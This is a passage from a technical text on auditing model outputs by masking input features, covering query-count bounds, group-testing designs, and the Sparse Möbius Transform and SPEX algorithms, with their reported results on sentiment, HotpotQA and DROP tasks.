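All these calculations assume a limited number of possible replies. If the replies are real numbers with unlimited precision, v is infinite and counting alone gives no useful limit. Suppose the auditor knew that there were no interactions and that passage i either had no effect or added exactly 2ⁱ to the output. A single query with all the passages shown would be enough, because the binary digits of the reply would show which passages matter. The reply could have 31 decimal digits. No real model has such convenient coefficients, but the example shows that one very precise reply can replace many queries.

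The minimum number of queries therefore depends on how many digits the API returns. The following table gives this minimum for identifying the 20 sets in the 100-passage example, without finding their coefficients.

| Reply | Possible values | Bits at most | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 286 |
| Score from 0 to 1, one decimal place | 11 | 3.5 | 83 |
| Log-probability from −10 to 0, two decimal places | 1,001 | 10.0 | 29 |
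| Log-probability from −10 to 0, four decimal places | 100,001 | 16.6 | 18 |

The lower rows are optimistic because extra digits help only if they reflect the model's behaviour. Digits that change when the auditor repeats the same query are noise.

Extra precision also doesn't reduce the number of queries needed in the worst case. If a model's coefficients are whole numbers, its replies are too, however many decimal places the API prints, so a method that has to work for every sparse function still needs at least 44 queries. An auditor can hope to use fewer only on models whose coefficients are irregular enough to tell from a sum which of them it contains.

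Another limit applies no matter how precise the replies are. Suppose the auditor already knows which 20 sets matter and wants their exact coefficients, which can be any real numbers. Each reply gives one linear equation in 20 unknowns. With fewer than 20 equations, infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit the replies, so the auditor needs at least 20 queries.

Twenty are also enough. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) describes a solution that uses one query per known set. For AND coefficients, each mask shows exactly the features in one of the sets, and the auditor solves for the smallest sets first. In the four-feature example, the masks 1000, 0110 and 1001 return 2, 5 and −1, so the coefficient of {1} is 2, that of {2, 3} is 5, and that of {1, 4} is −1 − 2 = −3. Most of the work in an audit is finding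 the right sets, which accounts for 286 of the 372 bits in the 100-passage example.

### The need for assumptions

The low figures all depend on the function being both sparse and low-order. Without any assumptions, the auditor has to query every mask, because changing the function's output on one mask would not affect the reply to any other. Van Doornmalen and colleagues point out that the auditor needs all 2ⁿ queries even to be sure which mask gives the highest output.

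Writing out such a change in AND terms shows which assumption excludes it. In the four-feature example, suppose the auditor queries every mask except 0110. The function that equals 1 on that mask and 0 everywhere else is

x₂x₃(1 − x₁)(1 − x₄) = x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃ − x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

Adding to f a function that is nonzero on only one of the 16 masks leaves the other 15 replies unchanged. Every such function includes an interaction among all four features or, in the general case, among all n. Assuming that interactions involve fewer than n features therefore rules out all such changes. Assuming sparsity alone does not, because a change that affects only the full input adds just one coefficient, on all n features.

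Even with a limit on the order, however, an audit can need many queries. If D is the number of sets of at most d features, van Doornmalen and colleagues prove that a deterministic method that knows only the order needs exactly D queries when replies are exact. Suppose the auditor sends fewer than D queries and every reply is zero. The replies give fewer than D equations in D unknown coefficients, so some nonzero function h also satisfies them all. The auditor cannot tell h from −h or from the zero function. For n = 100, D is 5,051 for interactions up to pairs and 166,751 up to triples. Randomised methods can save at most half of these queries if the auditor wants a small error on every mask and a small chance of failure.

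Together, the results for n = 100 show how many queries each assumption saves. The rows with 20 coefficients assume whole numbers from 1 to 20 and exact additive replies.

| Assumption | Minimum queries |
|---|---|
| None | 1.27 × 10³⁰ |
| Order at most 3 | 166,751 |
| Order at most 2 | 5,051 |
| 20 coefficients of any order | 235 |
| 20 coefficients, order at most 3 | 44 |
| 20 coefficients, order at most 2 | 32 |

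The first three figures are exact for deterministic methods, while the last three are lower bounds, so a real design may need more queries. Assuming sparsity reduces the minimum far more than limiting the order to 3 does, but combining the two reduces it by another factor of five.

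## Finding a hidden set by testing groups

When a single interaction drives the output, an auditor can find the features involved with a method first proposed to reduce the number of blood tests. In the 1940s the US Army screened large numbers of conscripts for syphilis, and nearly every test came back negative because the disease was rare. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, so the laboratory tests each man separately only after a positive result.

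If k of n people are infected, the best pool size is √(n/k), according to *Group Testing*, and the scheme takes at most 2√(nk) tests. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, that means 100 pools of 10 people. At most 10 pools can be positive, so the second round takes at most 100 tests, for a total of at most 200 instead of 1,000. The University of Cambridge tested its students this way during the Covid-19 pandemic, in pools of about eight.

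There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 people out of 1,000, so the counting bound gives a minimum of 78 tests. Dorfman's scheme takes more than twice as many because its pools are small. A pool of 10 is positive only about 10% of the time, so testing it yields less than half a bit of information. A pool of 67 would be positive about half the time.

### Masking as a group test

In an audit, features replace people, the features hidden in a query form the pool, and the members of the interaction are the items to find. If the function has just one AND coefficient, the output changes exactly when the pool contains at least one member of that coefficient's set. Kang and colleagues formalized this link in 2024.

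Suppose that three of the 100 passages jointly supply the answer and nothing else matters. Hiding 30 other passages does not change the reply, while hiding any of the three removes the whole effect. The number of items to find, k, therefore equals the order of the interaction, d, which is 3 here.

If any one of ten passages can supply the answer, the auditor instead starts with every passage hidden and shows one pool at a time. The answer becomes likely exactly when the pool contains at least one of the ten.

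Real replies change a little whenever the auditor removes text, so the auditor must decide in advance how large a change counts as positive. The methods below assume that this decision is always correct, and noisy replies require extra tests.

### Binary splitting

An adaptive design can use each result to narrow the search. Frank Hwang published an efficient method of this kind in 1972, known as generalized binary splitting. In the version that Erginbas and colleagues use, the auditor proceeds as follows:

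1. Divide the n features into d blocks of about equal size.
2. Hide one whole block. If the output stays the same, the block contains no member of the interaction, so move on to the next block.
3. If the output changes, hide only half of the block. If the output changes again, keep that half. If it doesn't, keep the other half, which must contain a member. Continue halving until one feature is left.
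4. Take that feature out of the block and go back to step 2 with the rest of the block.

For example, take 16 features and the function f(x) = 5x₆x₁₁, with d = 2. The reply to the full input is 5.

| Hidden features | Reply | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0 | The first block contains a member |
| 1–4 | 5 | It is among 5–8 |
| 5, 6 | 0 | It is 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 5 | Feature 6 is a member |
| 1–5, 7, 8 | 5 | The first block contains no other member |
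| 9–16 | 0 | The second block contains a member |
| 9–12 | 0 | It is among 9–12 |
| 9, 10 | 5 | It is 11 or 12 |
| 11 | 0 | Feature 11 is a member |

The auditor has now found two members, the most that d = 2 allows, and can stop after nine tests. The counting bound is seven, and hiding the features one at a time would take 16. An unchanged reply can identify a member, as in the fourth test, where the auditor learns that feature 6 matters because feature 5 doesn't, without ever hiding feature 6 alone.

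Finding each member takes about log₂(n/d) halvings. The auditor also tests each block once at the start and again after finding each member in it, so the total is at most about d log₂(n/d) + 2d. This is the O(d log(n/d)) bound in the theorem by Erginbas and colleagues. With 1,000 features and 10 members, the auditor searches 10 blocks of 100, each search takes at most 7 halvings, and the total is at most 90 tests. Finding one interaction among three of 100 passages takes at most 24 tests, against a minimum of 18.

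The blocks matter because halving all 1,000 features from the start wastes tests. With ten members scattered among the features, a pool of 500 almost certainly contains at least one, so testing it gives very little information. Searching without blocks takes up to 111 tests.

The drawback is that this method can take many rounds. If each of the 10 blocks contains one member, the auditor can run the 10 searches in parallel and finish in nine rounds, but if one block contains all 10 members, the auditor has to find them one after another, which takes 81 rounds.

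### Disjunct matrices

It is convenient to write a non-adaptive design as a matrix with one row for each test and one column for each feature, where a 1 means that the test hides the feature. Here is a design for the six words of the film review:

| Test | Her | acting | never | fails | to | impress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
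| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that "never" is the only word that matters. Then tests A and D are positive, and B and C are negative. B rules out "Her", "fails" and "to", and C rules out "acting", "fails" and "impress", which leaves only "never". This works whichever single word matters, because every other word appears in at least one test without the one that matters.

A matrix is k-disjunct if, for any k features, every other feature appears in at least one test that contains none of them. When k features are sought, the auditor rules out every feature that appears in a negative test, and the remaining features are the sought ones. The matrix above is only 1-disjunct. If "never" and "fails" both matter, all four tests are positive and the auditor cannot rule out any feature.

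Three tests are enough to find a single word among six, but the results are less convenient to read. In a design by Kang and colleagues, test 1 hides words 1 to 4, test 2 hides words 1, 2, 5 and 6, and test 3 hides words 1, 3 and 5. Word 1 makes all three tests positive, so no negative test rules out the other words. But each word produces its own pattern of results, which the auditor can look up. A matrix that gives every possible sought set its own pattern is called separable. Looking up patterns is easy for six words, but finding 10 features out of 1,000 would mean comparing 2.6 × 10²³ patterns.

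A grid is a simple way to build disjunct matrices for larger audits. For example, 100 passages can be arranged in a 10 × 10 square, with one test for each row, each column and each diagonal in one direction, where diagonals wrap around at the edges. Each passage is in three tests and shares at most one of them with any other passage. If there are two sought passages, they can appear in at most two of the three tests containing any other passage, so the remaining test rules that passage out. The design is therefore 2-disjunct, and it uses 30 tests.

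For interactions of three passages, an 11 × 11 grid with lines in four directions is 3-disjunct and has 44 tests. (The lower bound for 20 interactions in the previous section is also 44, by coincidence.) Each mask hides at most 11 passages, so the inputs stay close to the one under audit, whereas binary splitting hides as many as 34.

A non-adaptive design needs an upper limit on the number of features to be found before the audit starts. The auditor can check this limit with random masks. For example, if a single interaction has three members and each mask hides each passage with probability 21%, about half of the masks will change the output. If many more than half do, more than three passages matter.

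The number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of sought features. Known constructions of k-disjunct matrices use O(k² log n) tests to find up to k sought features among n, and any design with fewer tests than features needs at least (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. To see why, suppose a feature appears in at most k tests and shares each of them with some other feature. If one companion from each test is sought, all of those tests are positive whether or not the feature itself is sought. So each feature needs either a test of its own or at least k + 1 tests. If there are fewer tests than features, some feature has no test of its own and so appears in at least k + 1. Removing that feature and its tests leaves a design that must still work for k − 1 sought features, and repeating the argument gives the minimum. *Group Testing* lists this minimum as an important early bound on disjunct matrices.

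For k = 10 this minimum is 66, and a sharper version of the bound raises it to 105. A grid design for 1,000 features, with 37 × 37 cells and 11 directions, takes 407 tests. The usual proof that random disjunct matrices exist guarantees one with about 1,800 tests, which is more than hiding each feature separately would take. Designs with the same growth rate can therefore need very different numbers of tests at the size of a real audit.

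### The benefit of adaptivity

Non-adaptive designs need far fewer tests if the auditor accepts a small risk of error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 features matter, and each test hides each feature independently with probability 1/11. A test rules out an irrelevant feature if it hides that feature and none of the ten that matter, which happens 3.5% of the time. After 278 tests, the chance that any irrelevant feature has not been ruled out is below 5%.

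A second round can remove this risk and save tests. After only 100 random tests, about 28 irrelevant features remain along with the ten that matter. Hiding each of these 38 separately then identifies the ten with certainty.

| Method for n = 1,000 and k = 10 | Rounds | Tests | Certain to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 1 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Grid design | 1 | 407 | Yes |
| Random pools | 1 | 278 | No (95%) |
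| Dorfman's scheme | 2 | at most 200 | Yes |
| Random pools, then the remaining features singly | 2 | about 138 on average | Yes |
| Binary splitting | up to 81 | at most 90 | Yes |

If the auditor needs certainty, adaptive testing can take far fewer tests. A non-adaptive design needs on the order of at least min(k², n) tests, while binary splitting needs about k log₂(n/k). A few rounds are enough to close this gap. *Group Testing* describes a four-round scheme that never errs and whose average number of tests approaches the counting bound as n grows, provided k/n tends to zero.

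If a small chance of error is acceptable, the advantage of seeing earlier results before choosing the next test often disappears. *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback* (Aldridge, 2012) compares group testing to sending a message over a noisy line. Claude Shannon proved that letting the sender see what arrives does not increase the rate at which the line can carry information reliably. Similarly, seeing earlier results doesn't let a yes-or-no test carry more than one bit.

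Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Group Testing*, found exactly where adaptivity starts to help. They write k = n^θ, where θ is between 0 and 1, and let n grow. To find all the sought items with high probability, a non-adaptive design needs about

max{(1 − θ)/ln 2, θ/(ln 2)²} × k ln n

tests, while an adaptive design needs only the first of the two terms, which is the counting bound. The terms are equal at θ = ln 2/(1 + ln 2), or about 0.41. Below this value, adaptivity brings no first-order saving.

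The second term arises because sought items can mask one another. If a sought item appears only in tests that contain other sought items, leaving it out of the answer would not contradict any result. Ruling this out takes more tests as the number of sought items grows.

With n = 1,000 and k = 10, θ is 1/3, so the formula predicts no gain from adaptivity. With k = 100, θ is 2/3, and the formula predicts that a non-adaptive design needs 2.9 times as many tests as an adaptive one. These predictions hold only for very large n. For k = 10, the formula gives 66 tests, fewer than the 78 that exact counting requires, because it leaves out terms that still matter when n is 1,000.

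Two rounds are enough to close the gap above 0.41. In *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, Scarlett (2018) uses the first round to find nearly all of the sought items. In the second round, the tester checks each item flagged in the first round separately and searches the other items for any the first round missed. Decoding Scarlett's first round takes an impractical amount of computation with so few tests. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues solved that problem with a different design, which divides the items into compartments and decodes the compartments one after another. According to the 2026 edition of *Group Testing*, no one seems to have tried the design in practice yet.

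An auditor who may run out of money has another reason to prefer adaptive tests. *Group Testing* reports an all-or-nothing effect for large random designs in which half the tests are positive. An auditor can find nearly all of the hidden items with slightly more tests than the counting bound, but almost none with slightly fewer. With binary splitting, which is adaptive, an auditor who stops halfway keeps every member found so far.

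Group testing also saves tests only when the sought items are rare. *Novel Impossibility Results for Group-Testing* (Agarwal, Jaggi and Mazumdar, 2018) shows that if more than about 35% of the items are sought, non-adaptive pools are essentially no better than testing each item separately, even if a small risk of error is allowed. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues cite a later proof that extends this to any fixed share of the items as n grows. With adaptive tests, pooling stops helping at about 38%. In a short input like the six-word review, a pair is a third of the words, so the auditor may as well hide the words one at a time.

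### Several interactions at once

The 100-passage audit has 20 interactions instead of one. If the auditor treats any change in the output as a positive test, group testing finds all the passages that belong to at least one interaction. If the 20 sets were scattered at random, they would involve about 45 passages, too many for pooling to help. Even with a complete list of these 45 passages, the auditor would not know which of the 14,190 possible triples are interactions.

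Opposite effects can also hide a passage altogether. Suppose that the first coefficient in the four-feature example were 3 instead of 2:

f(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂x₃ − 3x₁x₄

The model returns 5 for the full input and still returns 5 when the auditor hides feature 1, because this removes both the 3 and the −3. An auditor using a group test would therefore rule out feature 1, although it belongs to two of the three sets. Erginbas and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no group of coefficients cancels, which is practically certain if the coefficients are random real numbers. But a real model's coefficients can nearly cancel, leaving a change that may be too small to notice.

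Numerical replies do contain information about the separate interactions. Each mask is a group test of every interaction at once, since it either removes a member of the interaction's set or leaves the set complete. If the auditor could see these results separately, the 44 masks of the 11 × 11 grid would identify all 20 interactions. Binary splitting would need a separate search for each interaction, with up to 20 × 24 = 480 tests in total, because the best next pool for one interaction is usually not the best for another. But the model returns only the sum of the coefficients whose sets are still complete, so the auditor needs further queries to work out which interactions contributed to it.

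## Sending all queries at once

An auditor can plan a batch of masks so that simple arithmetic on the replies sorts the coefficients into small groups. If a group contains only one coefficient, the auditor can read off its value and find its set of features by group testing. No mask depends on an earlier reply, so the auditor can send all the queries in a single round.

### Sorting coefficients into bins

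In the four-feature example, f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ − 3x₁x₄, the model returns 4 for the full input and 5 when the auditor hides feature 1. These two queries give the auditor the sums of two groups of coefficients. The coefficients whose sets do not contain feature 1 sum to 5, the second output, and the rest sum to 4 − 5 = −1.

With b features instead of one, the auditor queries all 2ᵇ ways of hiding and showing them, and always shows the rest. The auditor then applies the formula for AND coefficients to the 2ᵇ replies, as if the b features were the only ones. Each result is the sum of the coefficients in one bin, and two sets share a bin if they contain the same members of the chosen b. Signal engineers call this mixing aliasing and usually try to avoid it, but here it is deliberate, because if few coefficients are nonzero, many bins will contain just one nonzero coefficient.

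To find out what a bin contains, the auditor repeats the whole batch once for each feature, with that feature also hidden. Hiding feature i removes every coefficient whose set contains i. If the bin contains a single coefficient, its total either stays the same or becomes zero, and the features that make it zero are the members of the set. Any other value means that at least two coefficients share the bin. This test always detects two coefficients, because some feature belongs to only one of their sets. It can miss three or more only if some of them cancel exactly.

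### A peeling example

Suppose the auditor sorts the coefficients of the four-feature example into bins twice, once by feature 1 and once by feature 4. The table gives each bin's total, first with no extra feature hidden and then with each feature hidden in turn.

| Bin | No extra | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets without feature 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Sets with feature 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
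| Sets without feature 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Sets with feature 4 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

For instance, the 2 at the end of the row for sets with feature 1 is f(1110) − f(0110) = 7 − 5. The auditor can now find all the coefficients:

1. The bin for sets without feature 1 is always 5 or 0, and it is 0 when the auditor hides feature 2 or 3. So it contains one coefficient, 5, on the set {2, 3}.
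2. The bin for sets with feature 4 is always −3 or 0, and it is 0 when the auditor hides feature 1 or 4. So it contains −3, on the set {1, 4}.
3. The other two bins take three or more different values, so each contains more than one coefficient.
4. The set {1, 4} also belongs to the bin for sets with feature 1. Subtracting its share (−3, 0, −3, −3, 0) leaves 2, 0, 2, 2, 2, which is a single coefficient of 2 on the set {1}.
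5. Subtracting the shares of {2, 3} and {1} from the bin for sets without feature 4 leaves only zeros, so no coefficients remain.

The fourth step is called peeling. After identifying a coefficient in one sorting, the auditor removes it from its bin in every other sorting, which may leave another coefficient alone in its bin. The technique comes from codes for sending data over unreliable networks.

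The example uses ten different masks out of 16, which saves little. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues apply the same method to the film review, keeping only its four largest coefficients, and need 56 queries instead of 64. The design saves more on larger inputs, because each added feature doubles the number of masks but adds only a few queries.

### The Sparse Möbius Transform

Kang and colleagues turned these steps into an algorithm, the Sparse Möbius Transform, and proved how many queries it takes. The algorithm sorts the coefficients into bins three times, each time using a number of bins roughly proportional to s.

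The first version allows interactions of any order. The auditor picks three separate blocks of b features for the three sortings, and hides each of the n features in turn to identify the sets. This takes at most 3 × 2ᵇ × (n + 1) queries, or O(sn). The proof makes several assumptions:

- The s sets are a uniformly random choice from all 2ⁿ sets.
- The number s grows no faster than 2^(n/3), because the three blocks of b features have to fit into n.
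- The replies are exact, and all the other coefficients are exactly zero.

Under these conditions, the algorithm recovers every coefficient with probability at least 1 − O(1/s) as n grows. The theorem doesn't give a numerical failure rate for a fixed n and s because the big-O notation leaves out the constant.

In simulations with s = 100 and n = 1,000, the algorithm recovered the whole function from roughly 100,000 queries, out of about 10³⁰¹ possible masks. But the theorem assumes that interactions are uniformly random sets of features, so a typical interaction contains about half of all the features. With 100 passages, a typical interaction would involve about 50 of them at once, whereas the functions researchers find in practice are low-order.

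The second version is for low-order interactions, where sorting by single features works badly. If the auditor sorts by eight of the 100 passages, a random set of three passages avoids all eight 78% of the time, so most of the coefficients end up in one bin. The auditor therefore sorts by pools of passages, hiding or showing each pool as a block, and a set's bin depends on which pools contain at least one of its members. If each pool includes each passage with probability 21%, a set of three has a member in any given pool about half the time, so these sets spread evenly over the bins.

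Pools also reduce the number of queries needed to identify a set. The auditor hides the O(d log n) pools of a group-testing design instead of hiding n features one at a time, which reduces the total to O(sd log n) queries. For this bound, Kang and colleagues assume that the s sets are chosen uniformly at random from all sets of at most d features, that s grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and that d grows no faster than about n^0.409, the point at which adaptive group testing starts to have an advantage. The probability of success is again at least 1 − O(1/s) as n grows.

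In the 100-passage example, five pools for each sorting give 32 bins, and the 44 masks of the 11 × 11 grid can identify any set of up to three passages. Together with the unmodified batch, that makes 3 × 32 × 45 = 4,320 queries. If the 20 sets fell into the bins independently, there would be about a 0.6% chance that some pair shared a bin in all three sortings, so that peeling could not separate them. The total is far below the 166,751 queries of brute force but 80 times the minimum of 54 for a single batch.

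Kang and colleagues could not consistently recover the function without error in low-order simulations with up to 1,000 features, though the theorem might suggest more reliable results. They suspect that n was too small for the group-testing results to apply fully. They describe the setting of their algorithms as idealized in the abstract of the published version.

### Interactions that share features

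The assumption of random locations fits real inputs poorly. Of the 166,751 sets of up to three passages, 97% contain exactly three, so 20 sets chosen at random would almost never include a passage that matters by itself. Random sets also rarely overlap much, but in the film review, "never" and "fails" have large coefficients both separately and as a pair. Kang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect words that interact strongly in pairs to also appear together in important triples.

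Overlap matters because nested sets tend to fall into the same bin. For example, a pool separates the pair {1, 4} from the triple {1, 4, 7} only if it contains passage 7 and neither 1 nor 4, which happens 13% of the time. With five pools, the pair and the triple share a bin about half the time, compared with 3% for two unrelated triples. They share a bin in all three sortings about 12% of the time. If the 20 coefficients belonged to ten such nested pairs of sets, the design with 4,320 queries would fail to separate at least one nested pair about 73% of the time. Using eight pools instead of five would lower this to about 30% but take 34,560 queries.

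The evidence that large interactions nest comes from *ProxySPEX*. Butler and colleagues took the largest parity coefficients for 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removed one feature at a time from each coefficient's set, and checked whether the smaller set was also on the list. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets were. If the large coefficients were placed at random, a given set of up to three out of 100 features would be among the top 200 only about 0.1% of the time.

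This is strong evidence that parity coefficients are not randomly located, but much weaker evidence about AND coefficients, which the Sparse Möbius Transform recovers. Each AND coefficient produces a parity coefficient for every subset of its features, so a function with 20 unrelated AND coefficients would also score close to 100% on this test if the list were long enough to include all their subsets.

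Kang and colleagues reply that they chose random locations to study how hard the problem is in general. When interactions are correlated, finding one gives a clue to where the others are, so a method that works without such clues suggests that the correlated case is solvable too. This is a reasonable claim about the problem, since the counting bound falls when interactions cluster. But it doesn't apply to this algorithm, which doesn't use the clues and performs worse because of the extra collisions.

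### Parity bins in SPEX

A year later, the same group published SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which sorts parity coefficients instead of AND coefficients. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues explain that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because computing AND coefficients amplifies small errors in the replies. The auditor can still convert the parity coefficients to AND coefficients afterwards.

For each sorting, the auditor draws b random masks that show each feature with probability one half. The auditor then combines them in all 2ᵇ possible ways, showing a feature if an odd number of the combined masks show it. With b = 2 and the masks 1010 and 0110, the four combinations are 0000, 1010, 0110 and 1100. In the four-feature example, the replies are 0, 2, 5 and 2. Averaging them with four different patterns of signs gives the totals of four bins:

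| Signs of the replies | Total | Parity coefficients in the bin | Total after flipping feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 2.25 | ∅ (1.5), {4} (0.75) | 2.25 |
| + − + − | 0.25 | {1} (−0.25), {2, 3} (1.25), {1, 4} (−0.75) | −2.25 |
| + + − − | −1.25 | {2} (−1.25) | 1.25 |
| + − − + | −1.25 | {3} (−1.25) | −1.25 |

The last column comes from a second batch, in which the auditor flips feature 2 in every mask, hiding it where it was shown and showing it where it was hidden. This reverses the sign of each parity coefficient whose set contains feature 2 and leaves the others unchanged. The total of a bin with one coefficient can therefore change sign but not magnitude, so the bin that goes from 0.25 to −2.25 must contain more than one. The bin with ∅ and {4} appears to contain only one coefficient until the auditor flips feature 4, which lowers its total from 2.25 to 0.75.

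Random combinations of this kind are much better at separating sets that share features. Any two different sets have exactly a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of falling into the same bin, however many features they have in common. With b = 8, that is 1 in 256, whereas eight pools of passages leave the pair {1, 4} and the triple {1, 4, 7} in the same bin about a third of the time. The bin assignments are still somewhat dependent. For example, if {1} and {2} share a bin, then {1, 2} and ∅ also share one.

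### Identifying sets with an error-correcting code

Flipping the features one at a time would take n extra batches for each sorting. Kang and colleagues reduce this number with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The code adds check bits to a message, and each check bit records whether a certain group of message bits contains an even or odd number of ones. If a few bits are corrupted in transmission, the receiver can use the check bits to identify them.

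In SPEX, the auditor flips one of these groups of features at a time. The sign of a bin with one coefficient changes if the set contains an odd number of features from the group. The pattern of sign changes over all the flips therefore matches the check bits for a message with a one for each member of the set and zeros elsewhere. The auditor gives the decoder these check bits and a message of all zeros. The decoder corrects the missing ones as if they were transmission errors, and their positions identify the members of the set.

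The code can correct up to t errors, which include both the members of the set and any signs flipped by other coefficients in the bin. Kang and colleagues use t = 5 because most of the interactions they look for involve fewer than five features. A pair leaves room for three wrong signs, while a set of five leaves none. If the first attempt fails, the decoder can run again with the least certain signs reversed.

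Before accepting a set, the auditor checks that it belongs to the bin where it was found and that the observed totals closely match the pattern the set should produce. The auditor then estimates the set's coefficient, subtracts it from the set's bin in each of the three sortings, and repeats until no new sets appear.

### The number of queries and the choice of b

With C sortings, 2ᵇ masks in each and about t log₂ n groups of features to flip, the total is roughly

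C × 2ᵇ × t × log₂ n

For C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 100, this comes to about 25,500 queries. Kang and colleagues list 31,488 queries for this size, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths. The shortest one that fits 100 features has 40 check bits, and the auditor also needs the batch without any flips, so the exact count is 3 × 256 × 41. The same code works for 93 to 215 features, so merging a few passages to get from 100 features down to 92 would save 3,840 queries, and splitting the text into 200 parts would not add any.

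The auditor has to choose b before seeing any replies, which means guessing how many coefficients matter. With too few bins, most contain several coefficients and peeling soon stalls. For three sortings with evenly filled bins, peeling almost always succeeds when the total number of bins is more than about 1.22 times the number of coefficients, and almost always stalls below that. This threshold is exact only for large numbers of coefficients.

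| b | Bins in three sortings | Most coefficients peeling can separate | Queries for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | about 39 | 1,968 |
| 6 | 192 | about 157 | 7,872 |
| 8 | 768 | about 628 | 31,488 |

The 20 AND coefficients in the 100-passage example become up to 141 parity coefficients, so b = 6 would be barely enough. Each increase of one in b doubles the number of queries, to 15,744 at b = 7, so guessing high to be safe can add thousands of queries. If the guess is too low, the auditor can add one more random mask to each sorting. This doubles the number of combinations, but the auditor already has the model's outputs for half of them and only needs to query the rest in a second round.

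The choice is harder for real models because their many small coefficients make the signs in every bin less clear. A larger b spreads these coefficients over more bins, so it can help even when the number of large coefficients is modest. Kang and colleagues offer no theorem for SPEX and leave the analysis to future work. They report that the earlier sparse transform they started from failed on every problem in their paper.

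### Tests of faithfulness

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. The first used DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, on 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words. The other two used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open chat model, on 100 inputs each from HotpotQA and DROP. DROP's questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP. In both question-answering tasks, the value function measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer.

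The experiments used b = 8 and measured R² on 10,000 fresh random masks for each input. The single-feature baselines were LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values. The interaction baselines were Faith-Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor, all of which have to list every possible set up to the chosen order. The table gives the best result of each kind for selected input sizes.

| Task | Features | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best interaction index |
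|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| Sentiment | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | too large to run |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too large to run |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too large to run |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
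| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too large to run |

For inputs of 64 features or more, SPEX beat the best single-feature method in every group, by 0.04 to 0.24 in R². This is good evidence that interactions matter in long inputs and that SPEX finds some of them. For inputs of 16 to 63 features, fitting all pairs or triples directly did about as well as SPEX, and slightly better on HotpotQA. For the shortest HotpotQA inputs, with 8 to 15 sentences, SPEX had an R² of 0.87, against 0.77 for triples and 0.84 for sets of up to four.

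Kang and colleagues also report an R² of 1.00 for reviews of 8 to 15 words, but this is little evidence of efficiency. Their design requires at least 16,128 queries. An input of up to 13 words has at most 8,192 masks, so testing every mask would have taken fewer queries for those inputs.

The HotpotQA group with 64 to 127 sentences is the closest match to the 100-passage example. There the surrogate had 73 parity coefficients on average and left more than a third of the variation unexplained. It is also unclear whether inputs of this size needed such an elaborate design. With 100 features there are only 5,051 sets of up to two, so about 30,000 replies would be plenty to fit a coefficient for every pair. Kang and colleagues similarly say in their appendix that a more refined version of SPEX would use n and d to decide whether to fit all the parity coefficients directly. They ran no second-order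 comparison for inputs of 64 features or more.

The results depend heavily on a large query budget. In later tests, Butler and colleagues allowed between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. SPEX became competitive with a simple fit of single-feature effects only towards the upper end of that range.

In another test, Kang and colleagues used each surrogate to pick the features whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and measured the actual change. SPEX did better than the single-feature methods on long inputs in all three tasks. This test is closer to what many auditors want because it starts from the full input rather than random masks that hide about half of it.

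### Human annotations and the trolley problem

In HotpotQA, people have labelled the sentences needed to answer each question, and there were never more than three in these examples. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated the share of sentences in each interaction that were labelled. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every number of queries they tried, and it needed relatively few queries to come close to its best score. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

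However, the labels are a weak test of interactions. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) object that the annotations are a flat set that doesn't show how the items combine. A method that listed each labelled sentence separately and found no interactions would get full marks for those entries. The labels also record which sentences a person needs, and a model may have reached its answer in some other way. Sanchez and Yu add that SPEX, which Yu co-authored, has been tested on only a handful of datasets, and they would like to see dozens.

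Kang and colleagues tested a closed model, GPT-4o mini, on an altered trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the five people, pulling the lever may strain a muscle, and the model has to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. The value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", so the method needs an API that returns log-probabilities. Kang and colleagues take the negative joint effect of both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" as a sign that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle.

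In a follow-up, Butler and colleagues replaced these four words and nearly eliminated the errors. This is better evidence than any R² because it tests a prediction on new inputs. A control that replaced other groups of four words would make the evidence even stronger, since any heavy rewording might make the puzzle less familiar.

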